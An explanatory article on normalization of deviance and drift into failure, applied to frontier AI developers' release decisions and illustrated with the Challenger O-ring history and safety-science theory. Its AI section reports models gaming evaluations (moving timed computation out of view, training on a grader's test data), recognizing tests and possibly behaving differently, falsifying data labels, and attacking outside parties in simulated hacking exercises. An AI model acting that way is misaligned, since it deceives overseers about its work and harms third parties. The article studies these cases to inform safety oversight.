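# Normalization of deviance and drift into failure at AI developers

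## How an AI developer decides that a model is safe enough to release

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Drift into failure is the gradual loss of a safety margin through small steps that each looked reasonable to the people taking them. Sociologists and safety researchers developed these ideas to explain accidents in fields such as spaceflight and aviation. Critics of the AI industry now apply them to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose AI models are among the most capable. Whether the ideas fit depends on what these companies do before they release a model and on the standard they have promised to keep.

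AI companies have mostly written their own standards for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The practice was voluntary at first but now has some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but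 the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and so still decides much of what it must comply with. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for the AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

A threshold is a level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may not deploy it without robust safeguards. A Critical model would open a new route "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if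 the safeguards are inadequate. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development.

### One model's way to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after an unusually public run-up. It first trained the model on a large body of filtered data, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Reinforcement learning also teaches the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read this text, or have other models read it, for signs of trouble.

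Before release, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Astra's results on hacking evaluations were strong enough that OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

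*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's further testing of the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws, but the score was hard to interpret because the training data may have included material about those flaws. Staff therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

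Often the comparison instead ends in a rule-out, a judgment before release that the model has not reached a threshold. In a typical example from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. This is partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Such a judgment draws on a range of tests. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover its full range of models.

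Once a model is over a threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards, and it usually combines several. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems called classifiers screen for misuse, and a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorized. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers at first.

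Anthropic instead offers one underlying model in two forms, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When a safeguard flags a question to Fable, the system often passes it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Such restrictions can also hinder legitimate work, and OpenAI warned its users that its new checks would sometimes slow or stop it, including the work of people defending computer systems.

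Outside testing can lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks from AI, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. One of its tests asks for help in getting around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. With the safety classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the model's own refusals were a backup in case someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer.

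Under its framework, OpenAI may release a model like Astra if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published its evidence on the day of release in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card describes a model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses.

Astra's card reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked parties outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought revealed misbehavior less reliably than the reasoning of earlier models. The company still released Astra, on the grounds that it was more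 likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. This comparison with the previous model does not establish how safe a model has to be. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card, adding among other things a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Danger before release

A model can also do harm while only its developer has access to it. Staff test it and use it to write the company's code, sometimes without the safeguards that customers' versions have. By August 2026 this had happened at OpenAI, where AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion, which suggests that the weak point was the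 way it ran models internally.

The company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart one large reinforcement-learning run until August 28. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and put all of Astra's tool-using work under a monitor that can page a human to stop it. Before internal use, Astra models also had to pass an evaluation of alignment, which means acting as developers and users intend. Their use was then restricted for a period before more staff could use them as coding agents.

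Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm when used inside the company than when used by customers. If that is right, a list of public releases and their consequences leaves out the uses more likely to cause such harm.

### How a test can mislead

All these decisions rely on tests, and a model's behavior in a test can mislead the people who read the result. This happens in reward hacking, when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a clear case from the model's evaluation. The model was asked to make a training program run faster, and a timer measured one part of the program. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so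 the timer recorded little more than a quick lookup, although the training code was no better than before. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the card, describes this case and a second one, in which the model found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting system on it.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra frequently wrote in its chain of thought that the setting might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified the inaccuracies that revealed it. A model that can recognize a test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The institute noted that if Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly identified them as simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would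 do to real ones.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra appeared to behave well in the same round of testing. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that, because the model showed test awareness so often and the testing period was so short, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI then found even more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that without a change of course, it is safe to assume future versions will always know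 when they are being tested.

### Learning or losing

Developers now go through these steps every few weeks. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and for Opus 5.5 on September 22, then announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. No release has yet led to an observed catastrophe.

Anthropic has tightened some precautions and loosened others. For Opus 5.5, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks. In August, it had cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm as well as good. The stated aim was to block fewer harmless requests. That reason concerns a drawback of the safeguard and does not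 rely on a run of good outcomes. When a developer lowers a precaution after many releases without disaster, it is harder to tell whether it has learned that the precaution was unnecessary or has become less careful.

A developer that changes its precautions may have learned from experience. Developers chose their early precautions before anyone knew how people would use such models or how often a safeguard would interfere with legitimate work, and each release has provided evidence about both. Anthropic's Risk Report cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. A company that never adjusted to such experience would be ignoring useful evidence.

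Or the company may have lost part of its safety margin without noticing, since it can go a long time without a disaster while that margin shrinks. The record comes mostly from models weaker than the next one, and Anthropic concedes in the same report that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Schedules, competition and revenue all give the company reasons to prefer the more comfortable reading of the record.

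## Normalization of deviance: the idea and the Challenger case

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. It is one of the best-documented cases of an organization losing a safety margin. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions behind the accident and developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

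Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. As she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the official investigation seemed to describe managers who knowingly broke rules to launch on time. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed them. She then reconstructed the decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets from 1977 onward, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages, and concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

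In Vaughan's account, the same sequence repeated for years. Engineers noticed that a part was not behaving as designed and analyzed the problem, and they and their managers judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle came back safely, and when the problem recurred, the earlier decision served as a precedent. *NASA Revisited* (2006) describes how NASA accepted one anomaly and then more and more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. Reviewers came to compare new damage with damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed for none.

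### The O-ring record

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as backup, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty protected them from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

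In a 1977 pressure test, before the first flight, the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In a memo he drafted the next year, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol did not believe that the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

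Ships recovered the boosters after each flight, so engineers could inspect the seals. The table gives the Commission's record for the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, and for the nozzle joints. Erosion means hot gas ate away part of a ring, and blow-by means gas got past the primary ring before it sealed.

| Flight | Joint temperature (°F) | Damage to O-rings |
|---|---|---|
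| STS-1, April 1981 | 66 | None |
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70 | Field-joint erosion, 0.053 inches deep |
| STS-3, March 1982 | 80 | None |
| STS-4, June 1982 | 80 | Unknown; boosters lost at sea |
| STS-5, November 1982 | 68 | None |
| STS-6, April 1983 | 67 | Signs of heat in both nozzle joints |
| STS-7, 8 and 9, 1983 | 70–73 | None |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
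| 41-C, April 1984 | 63 | Nozzle erosion; signs of heat in a field joint |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 70 | Field-joint erosion; nozzle erosion and blow-by |
| 41-G and 51-A, October and November 1984 | 67 | None |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53 | Erosion and blow-by in two field joints; first heat effect on a secondary ring; nozzle blow-by |
| 51-D, April 12, 1985 | 67 | Nozzle erosion |
| 51-B, April 29, 1985 | 75 | Nozzle erosion of 0.171 inches on a primary ring and 0.032 on its backup |
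| 51-G, June 1985 | 70 | Nozzle erosion and blow-by |
| 51-F, July 1985 | 81 | Signs of heat in a nozzle joint |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 76 | Nozzle erosion |
| 51-J, October 3, 1985 | 79 | None |
| 61-A, October 30, 1985 | 75 | Blow-by in two field joints; nozzle erosion |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 76 | Nozzle erosion and blow-by |
| 61-C, January 12, 1986 | 58 | Field-joint erosion; nozzle erosion and blow-by |
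| 51-L (Challenger), January 28, 1986 | 31 | Shuttle destroyed |

The erosion on STS-2 was the deepest ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, but nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once pressure had opened the joint, and reclassified the seal as a single point of failure. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived that requirement the following March. But managers at NASA and Thiokol kept assuming that the secondary ring would usually work.

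After 41-B, NASA and Thiokol went through Vaughan's whole sequence. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with a simulated 0.095 inches of erosion still sealed. Because of that margin of about 5%, NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", even though the rings were never supposed to erode.

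The test meant to confirm that the rings sealed made the damage more common. Technicians forced air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty and leave a path for hot gas. When they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the higher pressure could contribute to erosion but accepted it to be sure the joint passed its check.

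Flight 51-C was the coldest launch yet, and Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". A ring has to spring back quickly to fill the gap as the metal moves, and later tests showed that cold slowed it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

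Then, on 51-B, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all and eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last launch. He attributed the failure to a badly seated ring, which the weaker leak test had missed but the stronger one would catch. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had been wrong, the similar analysis of the field joint was suspect too.

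Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals, but its engineers complained of delays and lack of support. In December 1985 the company asked NASA to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed them. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." An entry on January 23, five days before the launch, marked the problem closed. Mulloy later said this was an error.

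### The night before the launch

On January 27, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. In the teleconference that followed, which the Commission reconstructed from participants' testimony, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. He could not quantify the danger when asked. Someone noted that 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the deciding factor.

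Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" at the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

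Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail.

They also overlooked evidence they already had. People on the call compared only flights with damaged seals, and those flights showed no clear relationship between damage and temperature. A relationship appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had field-joint damage or signs of heat, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights all being among the seven affected would have been about 1 in 250. The two senior managers responsible for the final decision, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, never heard about the dispute.

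### Why the pattern persisted

In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes this history to three connected causes. The first was the culture of the group that worked on the boosters. Every mission had anomalies on many parts of the shuttle, so one more did not stand out as it does in hindsight. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow a bad one and suggest that a fix had worked. In late 1984, for example, two clean flights followed 41-D. Other signals seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol described the cold before 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By 1985, damage was so frequent that it looked like normal operation.

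The second cause was what Vaughan calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money each year, and meeting the launch schedule helped to secure it. Managers stopped flights for obvious threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but they did not make time to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following every procedure also reassured them that they had done what safety required.

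Vaughan's third cause, structural secrecy, is the way division of labor and hierarchy can obscure a problem without anyone hiding it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, but the upper levels depended on the project groups for their information. After 51-C, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold was condensed into a one-page chart that left it out. Vaughan argues that this structure kept senior officials from seeing how serious the O-ring problem was. That fits the testimony better than her broader claim that everyone at the agency knew about the problem, which is too strong. The chief of the astronaut office told colleagues after the accident that it was "the secret seal", unknown to the people he worked with. Vaughan found the same three causes behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

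### Feynman's appendix

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

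The split between managers and engineers was less clear for the main engines, because the engineers also disagreed with each other. NASA management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". In one earlier flight, erosion had gone a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring, while in a test the ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the joint to a bridge built to bear three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads or weak materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.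 Similarly, erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could rule out that the next erosion would be three times as deep. Thiokol's mathematical model did not remove this doubt, since some of the measurements used to fit it were twice what it predicted.

Feynman found that the rules for the engines' turbine blades had loosened in a similar way. The original principle was to certify a part for half the time that two samples had run without failure. When blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest crack, rather than half that time. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

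Feynman compared continuing to fly because earlier flights had survived to playing Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineering analysis and the successful flights had convinced people that flying was safe. The two claims are compatible, since Feynman was describing the risk NASA took and Vaughan was describing what its staff believed about that risk.

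### What counts as normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance differs from deliberate wrongdoing in what the people involved believed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of violating a safety norm and knowingly violate it. Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan on this point. Even he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, because tests suggested that the secondary ring would work in the first moments after ignition. By July 1985, however, he was warning Thiokol in writing that the accepted position was mistaken and could lead to deaths. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.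 If they should have known but did not, they still made a mistake in Vaughan's sense, though a blameworthy one.

Normalization also does not require anyone to break a rule. Mulloy had the authority to waive his own launch constraint. The Commission found that Marshall had not reported the constraint to the next level of management, though NASA's procedures required it to, so compliance may have been less complete than Vaughan suggests. But seven launches with the constraint in force would have been just as dangerous with perfect paperwork.

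Groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, explains less of the history. It may help explain why nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked at the end of the teleconference if anyone disagreed. But engineers at Marshall and Thiokol had argued openly about the joint for eight years. Normalization can continue despite open disagreement if each argument ends with permission for one more flight.

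An organization can also change a standard openly, by stating the old standard, explaining why it was wrong, and giving evidence that does not rely on the absence of harm so far. A signed waiver is not enough. The 1982 document that declared the secondary ring unreliable also cited test data suggesting that the ring would stay in place, so NASA relaxed the requirement for a backup partly because it assumed it still had one.

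### A rule that was too strict, and an anomaly that was explained

Normalization of deviance describes how people came to accept a departure from a rule, and it does not establish that the departure was dangerous. If a rule was too strict from the start, people who depart from it only because nothing has gone wrong lose no real safety, but they have still normalized a deviance. The 53°F limit that Thiokol proposed may have been such a rule, since it was simply the lowest temperature of any previous flight. That made the limit arbitrary, but it was no evidence that launching at 31°F was safe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the supposed lower limit of the motor's qualification. He doubted that every part of the motor had qualified even at that temperature.

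Accepting what remains of a problem is ordinary learning, not normalization of deviance, if engineers know the cause, have tested the remedy and can predict when the problem will recur. Feynman credited the engine teams with much work of this kind. Of about 16 serious failures in testing and flight, 13 came in the first half of the engines' running time.

The O-rings are a harder case because Thiokol's explanation was partly right. Holes in the putty did cause erosion, and stronger leak tests did produce more of it. But the explanation included a predicted maximum depth of 0.090 inches, and the erosion on 51-B was deeper. NASA and Thiokol then explained the affected joint separately and kept relying on the earlier analysis for the others. An explanation justifies accepting an anomaly only if people are prepared to stop accepting it when the explanation's predictions fail.

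### How much could anyone have known?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch emphasize how uncertain the engineering was. Their chapter on the accident, *The naked launch*, examines how people assigned blame for it. According to The Society Pages' summary of their argument, repeated tests gave inconsistent measurements of the gap in the joint, and NASA and Thiokol each considered their own method more scientific. This is a problem for Vaughan's concept because, if engineers always work with disputed data and unexplained behavior, "deviance" may be a label that people apply only after an accident. *Spacemen behaving badly*, a review in Times Higher Education, accepts that the launch was a mistake but objects that it is unclear what the participants should have done to avoid the charge of error.

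Facts available before the launch answer much of this objection. The designers had expected no erosion. The 0.090-inch limit had failed, and the seal was formally classified as a single point of failure. The temperatures of all the earlier flights were available to plot. Together, these facts were a strong reason to delay a launch at 31°F, even without settling how wide the gap was.

It remains unclear how much unexplained damage should have grounded the fleet in 1984, when there was less evidence. Requiring complete understanding, as Feynman did, would stop almost any new technology, and Vaughan's concept does not provide a less demanding threshold. The concept also comes from a case chosen because it ended in disaster. According to a biographical note in Vaughan (2024), she later studied air traffic control as a "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right. Barkett and colleagues,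 who apply the concept to AI companies, acknowledge the same limit in their own case studies, which show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

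## Drift into failure: how small, sensible steps use up a safety margin

At NASA, people could see the anomalies they came to accept. A few days after the loss of Columbia in 2003, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about as large as the one that had struck the shuttle. He discounted it as a probable cause of the accident and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan points out that someone in the same job could have said this about O-ring erosion before Challenger. Normalization of deviance involves either a warning sign that people can see and come to accept or a standard that they knowingly depart from.

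Drift into failure can happen without broken rules or ignored warnings. The term describes a whole system whose normal operation moves gradually closer to the point where it would fail. Everyone may be following the rules, because the rules themselves can change a little at a time, and there may be no warning until the margin is gone. Drift often occurs together with normalization of deviance, as it did with the shuttle's boosters. But a company can drift without normalizing any deviance if several departments each make a permitted change and nobody checks the combined effect. A search for broken promises and ignored alarms could therefore miss a shrinking margin at a frontier developer.

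### Work that moves toward an unseen boundary

The industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an influential model of this process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. If an organization crosses the first, it fails economically. If it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can accept. The third is the limit of safe operation, and crossing it can cause an accident.

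People have some freedom within this space because no set of instructions settles every detail of a job. They try different ways of working, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But workers also look for ways to save effort, and managers push to save money. These two steady pressures move the work away from exhaustion and bankruptcy, and so toward the limit of safe operation. People notice costs and fatigue every day, but they may not notice the safety limit until they cross it.

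Backup defenses make that limit harder to see. If a system has several, one can fail with no visible effect because the others still hold. Rasmussen concludes that when cost pressure dominates, such defenses are "likely to degenerate systematically through time". SecureBio found a loss of this kind in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had almost stopped refusing to help evade the checks on DNA orders, but testers could see this only with the classifiers switched off. A customer would have noticed no difference. There is no evidence that cost pressure caused the loss.

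One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrügge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions made at different times by people who were each trying to do their own work cheaply. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers all affected the ship's stability. The company moved the ship to Zeebrügge, where the berth's design affected how the crew docked. Managers also put the crew under time pressure. Few of these people could see how their decisions combined, even though how far one department could safely go depended on what the others had already done.

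Drift changes what counts as the cause of an accident. In Rasmussen's view, ordinary work prepares the way for a disaster until a normal variation in someone's behavior is enough to set it off. If an extra precaution had prevented that act, another would probably have set off the accident later. Rasmussen reads the court reports on the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster the same way.

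### Ten small cuts in maintenance

An invented example shows how a margin can disappear without anyone breaking a rule or getting a warning. A company replaces the bearings in its pumps every 400 hours. It does not know that these bearings never fail before 1,000 hours but often fail soon afterward, without showing wear first. Each year an engineer proposes lengthening the interval by 10%, and a manager approves the change through the proper procedure. They have good reasons to do so, since no bearing has ever failed, replacements cost money, and 10% is a small change.

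| Extensions so far | Replacement interval (hours) | Margin before failures begin (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 600 |
| 1 | 440 | 560 |
| 2 | 484 | 516 |
| 3 | 532 | 468 |
| 4 | 586 | 414 |
| 5 | 644 | 356 |
| 6 | 709 | 291 |
| 7 | 779 | 221 |
| 8 | 857 | 143 |
| 9 | 943 | 57 |
| 10 | 1,037 | None |

The record stays perfect through nine extensions. After the tenth, bearings begin to fail in service. The interval is now 2.6 times the original, although nobody asked for more than 10% at a time. Each extension also uses a larger share of the remaining margin. The first takes 40 of the 600 hours, or about 7%, while the ninth takes 86 of the remaining 143, or 60%. The manager sees the same 10% each time because each proposal starts from the previous interval. Comparing each proposal with the original 400 hours would show the total increase, but not the safe limit.

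Now suppose the purchasing department switches to a cheaper grease, and bearings now begin to fail at 900 hours. The failures then start after the ninth extension. Purchasing had tested the grease at the original 400-hour interval, where it worked perfectly, and maintenance did nothing different from the year before.

### Fine-tuning, practical drift and Dekker

The engineer and manager in this example are trying to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call this fine-tuning. They argue that repeated success changes what people believe about their chances of succeeding again. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system based on what has worked. In their account, each round lowers the real chance of success, and the process "continues until a serious failure occurs". This view is bleaker than Rasmussen's, in which safety campaigns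 can push back against cost pressure for as long as someone keeps them up. It is also too strong as a general rule, since an organization can remove some precautions without lowering its chance of success.

NASA's planetary program shows how hard it is to tell which precautions those are. In the 1990s, under a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", the agency landed Mars Pathfinder for much less than the Viking missions had cost in the 1970s. According to an article about the agency's own culture (NASA, 2013), people cited this as proof that the new methods worked and the old ones were unnecessary. But the same article links funding cuts and experiments in reducing bureaucracy to more failures as well as occasional successes. The older methods had failures too, including the loss of Mars Observer in 1993. Neither that loss nor Pathfinder's landing showed that NASA could do without the older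 precautions.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a different route to failure, which he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and identified no culprit. Snook attributes the accident partly to practical drift. Each unit adapts the procedure to its own conditions, and the adaptation may work well while the unit operates alone. It becomes dangerous when units have to work together and one wrongly assumes that another still follows the written procedure.

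Practical drift therefore involves a gap between rules and practice, which Rasmussen's model does not require. The company with the pumps had no such gap, because it rewrote its maintenance schedule each time. An auditor who compared practice with procedure would have caught the drift that Snook describes but missed the drift in pump maintenance.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker brought these ideas together in the book *Drift into Failure* (2011). Barkett and colleagues credit Dekker with explaining how the process unfolds over time. An organization under lasting competitive pressure moves toward the limit of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. Dekker also emphasizes complexity. *The Anatomy of Drift*, from Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, compares the three theorists and describes Dekker's version of drift as the result of choices that make sense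 locally but interact to create a risk that none would create alone. The cheaper grease is a simple example. If Dekker is right, checking each change separately cannot protect a complex system, however careful the checks are.

### The problem of hindsight

These theories rest largely on accidents, which are a biased sample. Imagine that 100 companies each make ten small cuts in their precautions, and five of them later have a disaster. Investigators study those five, find ten cuts at each, and conclude that small cuts lead to disaster. But the other 95 made ten cuts too, without a disaster. To learn whether the cuts mattered, the investigators would also need to know how often disasters happen at companies that made none.

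A wider collection of cases only partly solves this. Barkett and colleagues cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues (2023) of 33 studies in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. In every industry, the review found consistent evidence of the dynamics behind normalized deviance, such as false assurance from past success. NASA was therefore probably not unusual, but the review does not show whether safe organizations go through the same process.

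A related objection is that almost any history can be told as drift. Rasmussen points out that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing exactly what the rules require. An investigator can therefore always find departures from procedure after an accident. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to pick the departures that seem to lead to it and leave out the changes that made the system safer.

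The theory avoids this problem only when someone measures the margin before an accident. The pump company could run a set of bearings until they failed and compare the results with its replacement interval. If the interval was approaching the failure point, the company would know it was drifting even if no pump had broken down. Without such a measurement, calling the change "drift" adds little to the observation that practices changed.

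### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can avoid the problem of hindsight because the researcher controls the outcome and can compare people's reactions to different outcomes. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people respond to near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Their participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors.

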